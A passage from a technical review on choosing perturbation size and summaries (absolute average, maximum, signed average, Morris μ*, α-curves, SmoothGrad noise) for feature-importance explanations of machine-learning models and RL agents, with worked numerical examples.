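The one-step example and the car's policy have known equations, so their dependence on δ is certain. The evidence that the results are robust in Blackjack and Lunar Lander is weaker. The researchers judged the curves similar by eye, without reporting a correlation or how often the feature ranking changed. The environments are also small, with at most eight state features, and the researchers expect their causal models to struggle with agents that take images as input.

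Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, tested a wider range of sizes on Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Aurora receives the last ten values of three features: latency inflation, latency ratio and send ratio. To measure how far the output could move when one feature varied by up to 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, they used formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a range instead of testing a sample. They repeated this for four inputs. Latency inflation remained the most sensitive feature.

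They also reversed the calculation by fixing the change in the output, again at four levels from 1 down to 0.001, and looking for the smallest perturbation that produced it. Latency inflation needed a much smaller perturbation than the other two features. The order of the other two varied from input to input but depended little on the required change in output.

This is better evidence for a stable ranking than similar-looking curves, since the sizes differ by a factor of a thousand. However, latency inflation was zero in all four inputs. Yang and colleagues suggest that this explains its high score, because a small departure from zero may signal that a stable network is becoming unstable. The ranking could differ on a network that is already congested. Some perturbations were also unrealistic. Yang and colleagues note that the send ratio can't fall below 1 in practice, but it was exactly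 1 in two of the inputs, so half of the range they tested around it in those inputs was impossible.

Other recent work on agents has used a single size or a different kind of test. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one width for its blurring mask and one noise level for SmoothGrad. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses gradients of a learned causal model to explain agents in Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task. It tests whether the explanations vary between nearby states, not whether they depend on perturbation size. The gradients describe how the next state depends on the current one, so they don't directly show which features determined the action.

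*STACHE* (2025) explains an agent's action by giving the region around the current state in which the action stays the same and the nearest states in which it changes, so δ does not have to be fixed in advance. For the car, this would mean reporting the distance d to the switching point, which does not depend on perturbation size.

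## How should the size be chosen?

Researchers disagree about how to choose the perturbation size, δ. Wang and colleagues want it to be as small as computation allows, so that the score approaches the derivative. Scholbeck and colleagues want the analyst's question to determine δ, and they report the change without dividing it by δ.

### The derivative or the question

The small-step rule has an advantage for smooth models, because analysts who choose different small sizes get nearly the same score. For example, the rate score of 5x² at x = 1 is 10 + 5δ. Steps of 0.001 and 0.01 give 10.005 and 10.05, which differ by less than half a percent. Steps of 0.1 and 1 also differ by a factor of ten, but they give 10.5 and 15. Scores from two studies that used different tiny steps may therefore be comparable.

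This rule works only if the score stabilizes as δ shrinks, which it doesn't do near a jump, as in the braking car example. The rule is therefore least useful for agents with a few discrete actions, including most of those Wang and colleagues studied.

Scholbeck and colleagues choose the step size to match a change that someone cares about. In their housing example, they ask how one more room per dwelling would affect the median house value in a Boston district, so they raise the average number of rooms from 6.54 to 7.54 and keep the other features fixed. The step must also match the units of the training data. Losing one kilogram is a step of −1 if the model was trained on weights in kilograms, and −1,000 if they were in grams. Many analysts standardise features before training, which makes it easy to choose the wrong step. If the standard deviation of body weight is 15 kg, losing one kilogram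 is a step of about −0.067, and a step of −1 means losing 15 kg.

Dividing the change in prediction by the step size can mislead when the model is nonlinear. Suppose that 5 extra kilograms raise a patient's predicted risk by 10 percentage points. Dividing gives 2 points per kilogram, but if the model has a threshold at 4 extra kilograms, the first kilogram adds nothing. The raw change, 10 points for 5 kg, is correct whatever the shape of the curve. But raw changes depend on the step size even in a linear model, so readers need to see the step size next to every score.

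This approach gives little guidance when the analyst has no specific question. Someone ranking forty features of a credit model, for example, probably has no particular change in mind for most of them. For such cases, *fmeffects* suggests a default step of one unit or a measure of the feature's spread, and it lists the choice of step among the method's limitations. The size of a one-unit step also depends on whether the feature is recorded in grams or kilograms.

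The question-based rule seems the better starting point because it also covers the case where the analyst wants to know how steep the model is at a point, which the derivative answers. If the model is differentiable and the analyst has access to its internals, software can compute the derivative exactly, without perturbing the input. A very small δ is mainly useful for a smooth model that the analyst can query but not inspect, and rounding error then limits how small δ can be.

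### Rounding error

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so every computed output is slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest possible error in one output. The raw change is the difference between two outputs, so it can be wrong by 2ε, and dividing by δ turns this into 2ε/δ. Curvature also moves the forward slope away from the derivative, by about |f″|δ/2. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, add the two parts:

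error ≈ |f″|δ/2 + 2ε/δ

As δ shrinks, the curvature part of the error falls and the rounding part rises. The total error is smallest where its derivative with respect to δ is zero, so |f″|/2 = 2ε/δ², or δ = 2√(ε/|f″|). If the output and the curvature are both near 1, the total error is δ/2 + 2ε/δ and the best step is 2√ε. At that step, each part contributes √ε, so the total error is also 2√ε.

| Number format | ε | Best δ | Error at best δ | Error at δ = 0.01 |
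|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00000002 | 0.00000002 | 0.005 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.79 |

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in deep learning because it saves memory, can only represent multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. If the true slope is 1 and δ is 0.01, the computed change in an output in that range is either 0.0078 or 0.0156, so the rate score is 0.78 or 1.56 instead of 1. The input is rounded too. Adding 0.003 to an input of 1 gives 1 again, so the model receives the same value and the feature scores zero.

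In *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Mikulski and Uhl (2026) measured this trade-off on a neural network. They varied the step and compared the average of the forward and backward slopes with the exact derivative at at least a thousand points. Plotted against step size, the error formed a V, with most of it coming from rounding at small steps and from the shape of the function at large steps. In bfloat16 the error was lowest at a step of about 0.3, which is comparable to the whole range of inputs, and they concluded that the format has "no usable window". The best step is larger than in the table partly because averaging the two slopes cancels the curvature term, so a larger step adds less error.

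The best step also depends on the function, so no single number suits every model. Mikulski and Uhl find it by trying about 50 sizes and keeping the one that comes closest to the exact derivative. An analyst who can't compute the exact derivative can use a search by Shi and colleagues, which needs only the model's outputs and an estimate of ε. It calculates

r = |f(x + 4δ) − 4f(x + δ) + 3f(x)| / 8ε

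The numerator of r is zero for a straight line, so any nonzero value comes from curvature or noise. δ is too small if r is below 1.5, because noise dominates, and too large if r is above 6. For a function with curvature 10 and ε = 0.001, the search starts at δ = 0.037, which is too large, tries 0.009, which is too small, and accepts 0.023. The formula gives a best step of 0.02.

The error ε can also come from sources other than rounding, and Shi and colleagues include simulations with random elements and calculations that stop early. An online service that reports probabilities to two decimal places has an ε of 0.005, so with a curvature of 1 the best step is about 0.14, even if the model behind it runs in 64-bit arithmetic.

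In large networks, rounding errors accumulate over many operations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order in which a processor adds numbers can change a language model's output, and that a tiny numerical difference can change the next word when the two most likely words are nearly tied. Before attributing a changed word to a perturbation, an analyst should check whether the word also changes when the unperturbed input is run under different conditions, such as in a larger batch.

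Rounding matters less when the goal is to measure the effect of a one-kilogram change. Curvature is then part of that effect rather than an error, and the raw change is wrong by at most 2ε at any step size. The raw change only needs to be much larger than 2ε.

### Trees, counts and categories

For a decision tree, the distance between splits sets the lower limit on step size. A step that crosses no split leaves the prediction unchanged, however precise the arithmetic. Suppose the splits along a feature are 2 units apart, the prediction rises by 3 at each one, and the inputs are spread evenly along the feature. A step of 0.1 crosses a split for 5% of the inputs, which get a rate score of 30, while the rest get zero. A step of 1 crosses a split for half of the inputs, which get a score of 3.

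The average is 1.5 in both cases, but the small step gives a poor estimate of it. With 100 inputs, only about five have a non-zero score at δ = 0.1, and one more or one fewer changes the average by 0.3, compared with 0.03 at δ = 1. An analyst who can inspect the tree can choose a step at least as long as the usual gap between splits. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees with splits in different places, so their output has more and smaller jumps, and a shorter step may be enough. Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest checking the variance of the effects across inputs, which can indicate what fraction of the steps crossed a jump.

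Counts, such as the points in Blackjack, can't change by less than one. A binary feature can only flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 depending on its observed value. Since that step has length 1, the raw change and the rate score have the same magnitude.

Comparing a binary feature with a continuous one is harder. Flipping the binary feature moves it across its whole range, while the analyst may have moved the continuous feature by only 10% of its range. Measuring both changes in standard deviations doesn't solve this, because the same flip equals more standard deviations when one of the two values is rare. If a share p of the rows has the value 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a flip equals 2 standard deviations when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01.

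Categories such as types of weather have no distances between them, so the analyst can't divide by a step. Scholbeck and colleagues pick a reference category, switch each observation that isn't already in it to that category, and record the change in the prediction. With *fmeffects*, for example, an analyst can switch every dry day in a bike-rental dataset to rain. The analyst chooses a reference category instead of δ, so scores with "rain" as the reference measure the effect of a different switch than scores with "snow".

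### Inputs unlike the training data

A large step can distort a score by taking the input outside the data the model learned from. For example, the random forest whose scores became irregular above x = 4 was trained on data that followed x² plus random noise and ended at x = 5. On the true curve, a step of 1 from x raises the output by 2x + 1, which is 10 at x = 4.5 and 11 at x = 5. But a tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last split. A forest that followed the curve perfectly up to 5 would predict 25 for every input above 5. The step would then raise its output by only 4.75 from x = 4.5 and by nothing from x = 5, so the feature would seem to lose importance where its true effect is greatest.

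If a step moves an input outside the data, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest changing the step until the new point is back inside. Each score then avoids relying on predictions outside the data, but the perturbation size varies between inputs. In the example, shortening the step to 0.5 at x = 4.5 gives a correct raw change of 4.75, which the analyst can't sensibly average with raw changes from full steps. Leaving such inputs out keeps the size constant, but then the average no longer describes the upper end of the feature. A report should state which method the analyst used.

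A new value can lie well within a feature's range and still produce an unfamiliar input. For example, five-room flats and 30-square-metre flats are both common, but five-room flats of 30 square metres are not. Permutation importance creates many such combinations because it takes new values from other rows. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines this problem in random forests and neural networks and argues that the resulting scores can be highly misleading when features depend on each other.

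*TRIP* (2025) offers a test of whether permuting a feature makes a random forest extrapolate. Each tree bases its prediction on the training rows in one leaf, the group of rows that its splits put together. The test measures how far a permuted row lies from the training rows in its leaf, and compares this distance with the distance after permuting an artificial feature that is independent of all the others. If the distance is clearly larger for the real feature, the forest is extrapolating. An analyst could also use this distance to choose δ, by increasing the step until the distance starts to rise, although the test was designed for permutation.

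### Miscalibrated probabilities

Many scores measure the change in a predicted probability, so they also depend on whether that probability is still reliable after the perturbation. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability belong to the predicted class. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) tests whether classifiers are still calibrated on perturbed inputs. It measures the size of a perturbation as the share of features replaced, not the distance each feature moved. It replaces features with their averages in tables of data, and uses zeros or blurring in photographs.

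The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. Analysts normally fit one T on unperturbed data. In their method, ReCalX, Decker and colleagues instead divide the perturbation levels into bins and fit a separate T for each, using 200 examples with 10 perturbed versions per level. They measured the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, on at least 5,000 new examples per dataset. The table gives the largest error at any perturbation level for four of their sixteen main tests.

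| Model and replacement | No correction | One T | A separate T per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ResNet50 image classifier, zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Simple network, forest-cover data, averages | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.006 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data, averages | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

The single temperature increased the error in two of these tests and barely changed it in the credit test. ReCalX reduced the largest error in all sixteen tests, by at least 80% in every image test but only 7% for the tabular ResNet on the credit data. ReCalX's correction depends on perturbation strength, and its success suggests that one correction for all strengths isn't enough.

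A smaller perturbation isn't always safer, either. Across ten tabular datasets, calibration error tended to grow with the share of features replaced, and most of the image models behaved similarly. But for ResNet50 with features replaced by zeros, calibration was worst at the lower levels, so keeping perturbations small to avoid unreliable probabilities would have made the problem worse for that model.

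The correction can change scores a lot. Suppose a perturbation lowers the log-odds of a two-class prediction from 4 to 2. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a raw change of 0.10. If T is 1 for the original input and 2 at this perturbation level, the corrected log-odds are 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the raw change is 0.25.

Decker and colleagues also tested whether the corrected scores are better at identifying useful features. For each set of scores, they removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured how much its prediction error (loss) increased. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the corrected scores and 24% with the original ones. The corrected scores also changed less when the researchers slightly altered the input.

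This is good evidence that miscalibration distorts scores, but recalibration doesn't make different perturbation sizes interchangeable, because deleting 10% of the features and deleting 50% are still different changes to the input. The corrected scores also describe a model with adjusted probabilities, but an engineer who wants to know why a deployed system crossed an alarm threshold needs the probabilities that the system produced.

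### Choosing steps for several features

An analyst who scores many features needs a rule for choosing a suitable step for each one. Wang and colleagues use a share of the feature's range. Scholbeck and colleagues mention one standard deviation, a percentage of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data), and the mean or median absolute deviation. These rules can give very different steps for the same feature.

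Suppose feature A has a range of 100 but a standard deviation and interquartile range of only 2, because nearly all its values lie close together and a few lie far away. Feature B has the same range, but its values are spread evenly across it, so its standard deviation is about 29 and its interquartile range is 50. The model is f = A² + 5B, where A is measured from its average, and the analyst scores an input at A = 0.

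| Rule | Step for A | Step for B | Rate score, A | Rate score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| One standard deviation | 2 | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| Half the interquartile range | 1 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

A step of 10% of the range is five standard deviations for A but only about a third of a standard deviation for B. In any dataset, at most 4% of the values can lie five or more standard deviations from the average, so the step for A moves a typical input to a region where the model has seen little data. A also scores higher than B under this rule, while B scores higher under the other two.

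The range depends only on the highest and lowest values, so one typing error can change it greatly. Suppose A has 10,000 rows with an average of 50 and values from 0 to 100, and someone enters 1,050 by mistake. The step under the 10% rule jumps from 10 to 105, and the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 10. The interquartile range hardly changes. But if more than three quarters of the values are identical, as with a count that is usually zero, the interquartile range is zero and so is the step.

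One standard deviation is a reasonable default step for ranking continuous features within one dataset, unless outliers inflate it. It is less suitable for comparing scores across datasets. If body weight has a standard deviation of 12 kg among one hospital's patients and 18 kg among another's, two analysts who report "a step of one standard deviation" have used different perturbation sizes. Their scores could differ even if they use the same model and explain its prediction for the same patient. The analysts could reveal this difference by reporting the step in kilograms, or remove it by using the same number of kilograms.

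## Should positive and negative perturbations be averaged, or the larger taken?

Two analysts who use the same perturbation size can still get different scores if one raises the feature and the other lowers it. For S₁ in Wang and colleagues' one-step example, raising the feature by 0.1 gives a rate score of 6.68 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 5.08. An analyst who tries both directions can combine the forward slope D+ and the backward slope D− in several ways:

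- The signed average is (D+ + D−)/2.
- The absolute average is (|D+| + |D−|)/2.
- The maximum is the larger of |D+| and |D−|.

Wang and colleagues used the absolute average in their simulations and describe the maximum as a viable option. Their formula divides by δ, so for a negative step the analyst has to divide by |δ| to avoid a negative score. The signed average is the central difference, (f(x + δ) − f(x − δ))/(2δ), which analysts often use to approximate the derivative, as Scholbeck and colleagues point out.

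### How the three summaries are related

Let c be the signed average and s be half the difference between the two slopes:

c = (D+ + D−)/2

s = (D+ − D−)/2

Then c is the slope of the straight line that joins the two perturbed points, and s·δ is the gap between that line and the model at the observed value. For a smooth model, s is approximately δf″/2, so it measures curvature.

Adding and subtracting the definitions gives D+ = c + s and D− = c − s. If c and s have the same sign, |c + s| is |c| + |s|, and |c − s| is the difference between |c| and |s|. If they have opposite signs, the two results swap places. Either way, one of the two absolute slopes is |c| + |s| and the other is the larger of |c| and |s| minus the smaller. The first of these can't be less than the second, and half their sum is the larger of |c| and |s|. Therefore:

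maximum = |c| + |s|

absolute average = max(|c|, |s|)

The maximum is therefore always between one and two times the absolute average. The two are equal when c or s is zero, and the maximum is twice the average when only one of the two perturbations changes the output. The maximum includes the curvature term at every perturbation size, whereas curvature doesn't affect the absolute average unless the two slopes have opposite signs (|s| > |c|).

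For S₁, c is −5.88 and s is −8δ.

| δ | D+ | D− | Signed average | Absolute average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −5.96 | −5.80 | −5.88 | 5.88 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −6.68 | −5.08 | −5.88 | 5.88 | 6.68 |
| 0.735 | −11.76 | 0 | −5.88 | 5.88 | 11.76 |
| 1 | −13.88 | 2.12 | −5.88 | 8 | 13.88 |

The absolute average is 5.88 until δ reaches 0.735, and equals 8δ after that. The maximum is 5.88 + 8δ for every δ. Wang and colleagues report that the score of S₁ grows linearly with δ, which fits the forward slope or the maximum. The absolute average would have been flat at first, so they probably plotted a one-sided score, unless all the sizes they tried were above 0.735.

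Averaging therefore makes some scores comparable that otherwise wouldn't be. The absolute averages of S₁, S₂ and S₃ are 5.88, 3.44 and 3 at every size up to 0.735, so score vectors computed at 0.01 can be compared with those computed at 0.5. The averages stay constant because the action is a quadratic function of each feature, and averaging cancels the curvature of a quadratic exactly. For the cubic x³ at x = 1, the absolute average is 3 + δ², which rises from 3.01 at δ = 0.1 to 3.25 at δ = 0.5. The maximum rises much more, from 3.31 to 4.75.

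However, a constant average can hide a large difference between the two directions. At δ = 0.5, raising S₁ changes the action by 9.88 per unit and lowering it changes the action by 1.88 per unit, so the average of 5.88 is not close to either.

The maximum is also more sensitive to noise. In a linear model s should be zero, so any other value comes from rounding or randomness, and the maximum adds it to the score. Suppose the true slope is 1, but an error in the unperturbed output makes the computed slopes 1.1 and 0.9. The error cancels in the absolute average, which is still 1, but the maximum is 1.1. Across many features, the maximum is too high on average.

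### Jumps, valleys and features that can only move one way

Near a jump, taking the larger of the two scores instead of averaging them can double the result. For the braking car, only one of the two steps crosses the jump, so averaging gave a peak of 0.502, while taking the larger would have given about 1.004.

Choosing the average or the maximum can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, at δ = 1, perturbing feature A changes the output by 3 in one direction and not at all in the other, while feature B has a constant slope of 2. The maximum gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, so A ranks first. The average of the absolute changes gives A 1.5 and B 2, so B ranks first.

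Which summary describes a jump better depends on the model. The earlier decision tree, which rises by 3 every 2 units, has an overall slope of 1.5. With a step of 1, nearly every input has a split within reach on exactly one side. The absolute average there is 1.5, which matches the overall slope, while the maximum is 3. But if the tree had only one split, separating approved loans from rejected ones, an applicant just below it would care about the full jump, which averaging would halve.

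The signed average fails at a local minimum or maximum of the model's output. Suppose a model predicts crop yield, and a field already gets the ideal amount of water. If either 10 mm more or 10 mm less would lower the predicted yield by 4 units, the slopes are −0.4 and 0.4. The signed average is zero even though water matters, while the absolute average and the maximum are both 0.4.

Those two scores still depend on the perturbation size. In the earlier model f = 2x₁ + 5x₂², the ranking still reverses at δ = 0.4 when both directions are scored at the input (1, 0).

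Some features, such as binary features or those at the edge of their range, can only move one way. If the analyst treats the missing step as a change of zero, the absolute average wrongly halves the feature's score. If the analyst uses the one available slope, the score vector mixes one-sided and two-sided scores. The second option is better, but a report should list which features have one-sided scores.

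### Opposite signs across a dataset

The same problem arises when an analyst combines slopes from many inputs. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* introduced the Morris method in 1991. The method starts from a random point and changes one input at a time until each has moved once. Each step gives a signed slope, called an elementary effect. With k inputs and r random starting points, the method needs r(k + 1) runs and gives r elementary effects per input.

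Morris summarised each input's effects with two numbers. The mean, μ, measures the input's overall influence, and the standard deviation, σ, shows how much the effect varies because of curvature or interactions with other inputs. Effects with different signs can cancel in the mean, so an important input may have a μ near zero.

Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, proposed a third number, μ*, the mean of the absolute elementary effects. One of their tests used a function of 12 inputs that multiplies terms containing |4X − 2|, which is V-shaped with its minimum at X = 0.5. Most inputs had a μ of about zero because the positive and negative effects cancelled.

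To see why, suppose the output is a single V, |4X − 2|, and X can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The outputs are then 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2.

| Step | Elementary effects | μ | σ | μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −4, 0, 4 | 0 | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| 2/3 | −2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Taking absolute values stops the effects of different steps from cancelling each other, but it doesn't prevent cancellation within a single step. The step from 1/3 to 2/3 crosses the bottom of the V and ends at the same height, so its effect is zero. Larger steps cross the bottom more often, which is why μ* falls from 2.67 to 2. With very small steps, μ* would be close to 4, the steepness of the sides. So μ* still depends on the perturbation size, and can depend on it more than μ does.

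An analyst who looks at μ and σ together can spot an input whose effects cancel, because its σ will be high. Campolongo and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical for large models. They analysed a model of atmospheric sulphur chemistry with 56 inputs and 5 outputs. Using μ and σ together would have meant reading a separate plot for each output, and ranking by μ alone would have put inputs with strong negative effects at the bottom. With μ*, they could rank all 56 inputs for each output from 570 runs. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output.

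They recommend ranking inputs by μ* but also reporting μ, which needs no extra runs, to show the direction of the effect. If μ and μ* are both high, the effect nearly always has the same sign. If μ is near zero and μ* is high, the input raises the output in some parts of the input space and lowers it in others.

The absolute mean is now common but not universal. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of software that simulates the human body, uses μ* to rank seven inputs, with every step equal to two thirds of the input's range. It compares the rankings for simulated men and women, which is reasonable because both use the same summary and relative step. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), a benchmark of methods for explaining machine-learning models, still defines Morris importance as the plain mean of the elementary effects, which gives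 the V-shaped input above an importance of zero.

*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives a formula that combines μ* and σ into one score, √(μ*² + σ²), which favours inputs whose effects vary. An input with effects of −2 and 2 scores 2.83, while one with a constant effect of 2.5 scores 2.5, even though its μ* is higher. The combined score alone doesn't show whether an input's effect is large everywhere or varies a lot.

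### Between the average and the maximum

The warning from Pizarroso and colleagues that an average can hide a feature that matters only in a small region also applies to absolute averages. Their remedy is the α-curve, which shows a whole family of averages. If a feature's derivatives at N data points have absolute values t₁, …, t_N, the curve plots

M_α = ((t₁^α + … + t_N^α)/N)^(1/α)

for values of α from 1 upwards. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at α = 2 it is the root mean square. As α grows, the largest values count for more, and in the limit M_α is the maximum. The curve never falls as α increases.

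The absolute average and the maximum of a forward and a backward slope are the two ends of such a curve with N = 2. Between these ends, α = 2 gives √(c² + s²). For S₁ at δ = 0.1, this is 5.93, compared with an average of 5.88 and a maximum of 6.68.

Pizarroso and colleagues tested the curves on a function with eight inputs, of which only three affect the output:

Y = X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1·∛X₃

They drew 50,000 samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculated the derivatives exactly. From the formula, the average absolute derivatives are about 1.6 for X₁, 2 for X₂ and 0.08 for X₃, so X₃ looks almost irrelevant. But the cube root is extremely steep near zero, and the curve for X₃ climbs rapidly once α exceeds 4. In a sample of this size, the value of X₃ closest to zero is typically about 0.00002 from it, where the derivative is about 45. The largest derivative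 for X₁ is about 9, and the derivative for X₂ is always 2, so ranking by maximum puts X₃ first.

They take this as evidence that changes in X₃ near zero cause large changes in Y. But the steep stretch is so short that moving X₃ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes Y by only 0.02. With a step of 0.1, the rate score of X₃ can't exceed 0.74 at any input, so X₂ would rank above it even by the maximum. X₃ comes first only because the derivative describes an infinitely small perturbation.

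The maximum in this example also depends on the number of samples. With ten times as many samples, the value of X₃ closest to zero would typically be ten times closer, and the derivative there would be about 4.6 times as large. Two analysts with different amounts of data could therefore report very different maxima for the same function, while their averages would hardly differ.

The curves can be more informative on real data. In a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, blood pressure rose from the fifth most important feature at low α to the second at high α. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that blood pressure matters much more for some patients than for most, and they warn against removing a feature from a model just because its average is low.

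They also interpret a flat curve as a sign that the model is linear in the feature. That doesn't always follow, because the curve uses absolute values. A slope of −2 at half the data points and 2 at the other half also gives a flat curve. The analyst needs the signed average to rule this out.

A high percentile is a compromise between the average and the maximum. SHAP is software that divides each prediction among the features. Its documentation page *scatter plot* uses a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Age has the highest average absolute score, but capital gain has the highest maximum. Because a single unusual person can determine the maximum, the page suggests the 95th percentile as a more robust choice. Capital gain also ranks first by that measure, so its high rank doesn't depend on one outlier.

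### Choosing a summary

The absolute average suits an analyst who wants to know the typical response to a change that could go either way, such as a measurement error in a patient's blood pressure. The maximum is better for a worst case. If a safety engineer is checking whether a sensor error of 2 degrees could trigger an alarm, averaging would mix the direction that triggers it with the one that doesn't. But the maximum only covers two points, and it is zero if the model oscillates with a period of exactly δ. To find the true worst case, the engineer has to search the whole interval or use formal verification, as Yang and colleagues did for their network agent.

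If the direction matters, the analyst should report signed slopes. When D+ and D− have the same sign, the signed average summarises them well. When the signs differ, the analyst should report the two slopes separately, because averaging them may make the feature appear to have no effect. Sometimes only one direction is relevant. A patient's age can only increase, so someone who wants to know how a predicted risk will change over the next five years needs only the forward change.

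Scholbeck and colleagues suggest summarising effects across a dataset by dividing the inputs into groups with similar effects and reporting an average for each. They find the groups by fitting a decision tree to the individual effects. If an extra room raises the predicted price of houses in the suburbs and lowers it in the city centre, a separate average for each area is more useful than a single average, which could be near zero, or an average of absolute effects, which hides the direction.

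Scores computed with different summaries can't be compared, even if they use the same δ. For example, at the input (1, 0.1) with δ = 0.3, the function f = 2x₁ + 5x₂² has a slope of 2 along x₁ in both directions. Along x₂, D+ is 2.5 and D− is −0.5.

| Summary | x₁ | x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 2 | 1 | x₁ |
| Absolute average | 2 | 1.5 | x₁ |
| Maximum | 2 | 2.5 | x₂ |

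An analyst who averages will rank x₁ first, and one who takes the maximum will rank x₂ first, even if they run the same model on the same input with the same steps. No common factor converts one set of scores into the other, because the maximum is 1 times the absolute average for x₁ and 1.67 times for x₂. Even someone who knows both the absolute average (1.5) and the maximum (2.5) for x₂ can't recover the signed average, because they can work out only that |c| and |s| are 1.5 and 1 in some order. If the analysts publish D+ and D− for each feature, readers can calculate all three summaries.

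## Do gradients and smoothed saliency maps avoid the choice of size?

A plain gradient has no step size for the analyst to choose. If two analysts compute the gradient of the same smooth model at the same input, in the same units, they get the same score vector apart from rounding.

Using a gradient amounts to fixing the perturbation size at zero, so the score depends only on the model's behaviour right next to the input. The function max(0, x), the ReLU inside many neural networks, has a gradient of 0 at both x = −0.1 and x = −100. Raising x by 0.2 changes the output only in the first case, but the gradient is the same in both. Gradients also miss features in saturated regions and every jump in a decision tree.

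Saliency maps made from gradients are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the small-scale fluctuations described earlier cause this noise, and argued that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than its value at a single point. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, computes the gradient at the noisy input, repeats this many times and averages the results. The averaged map is smoother, but the method requires choosing a perturbation size, σ.

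### What SmoothGrad computes

The function x³ shows how σ enters the score. Its gradient is 3x², so at a noisy copy x + ε the gradient is

3(x + ε)² = 3x² + 6xε + 3ε²

The average of ε is zero and the average of ε² is σ², so the expected SmoothGrad score is 3x² + 3σ². At x = 1, this is 3.03 for σ = 0.1 and 6 for σ = 1, while the plain gradient is 3.

For the ReLU, the gradient at a noisy copy is 1 if x + ε is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected score is therefore the probability that x + ε is positive, which is the normal cumulative probability at x/σ.

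| x | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

SmoothGrad does distinguish an input just below zero from one far below it, but how sharply depends on σ. The ranking can depend on σ too. In the model f = 0.7x₁ + max(0, x₂) at x₂ = 0.1, x₁ always scores 0.7, while x₂ scores about 0.84 at σ = 0.1 and 0.54 at σ = 1, so x₂ drops from first to second. Taking more samples doesn't remove this dependence, because the expected score itself depends on σ.

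SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so positive and negative slopes cancel. The gradient of 5x² is 10x, and its average over symmetric noise with standard deviation σ is also 10x, whatever the value of σ. The score at x = 0 is therefore zero, although any step away from zero raises the output. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) recommends averaging the squared gradients instead. This removes the cancellation, but the score for 5x² then depends on σ. At x = 0 it is 100σ².

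Mehrpanah and colleagues also explain why maps made with different noise levels can look so different. If part of the model's output is a wave sin(kx), its gradient is k·cos(kx), so taking the gradient amplifies fast waves. Averaging over noise then multiplies this gradient by e^(−k²σ²/2), which suppresses the fastest waves. Together, the two steps act as a band-pass filter, which mainly keeps a middle range of frequencies. Among waves of equal height, those with k near 1/σ contribute most, so changing σ changes which part of the model's behaviour the map shows.

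The earlier function 2x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a gradient of 12 at zero, and 10 of that comes from a ripple too small to matter. Its SmoothGrad score there is 11.95 at σ = 0.0001, 8.07 at σ = 0.001 and 2.00 at σ = 0.01. An analyst who wants to ignore the ripple needs a σ several times larger than 1/k, where k is the ripple's angular frequency (1000 here), but usually doesn't know k.

### How much noise to add

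Smilkov and colleagues advised setting σ between 10% and 20% of the range of the input values. They chose these levels by looking at maps, because they had no ground truth to compare them with. They also noted that the ideal σ depends on the input.

Early tests showed that the choice matters within that range. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared maps made at σ = 0.2 with those at 0.1 and 0.3 for 1,735 photographs, and found large differences. The differences were smaller for classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels. For one type of network, the average rank correlation between maps was 2.5 times as high for the resistant version as for the ordinary one. This fits the straight-line condition, since such training tends to make a model's slopes change less from one point to the next.

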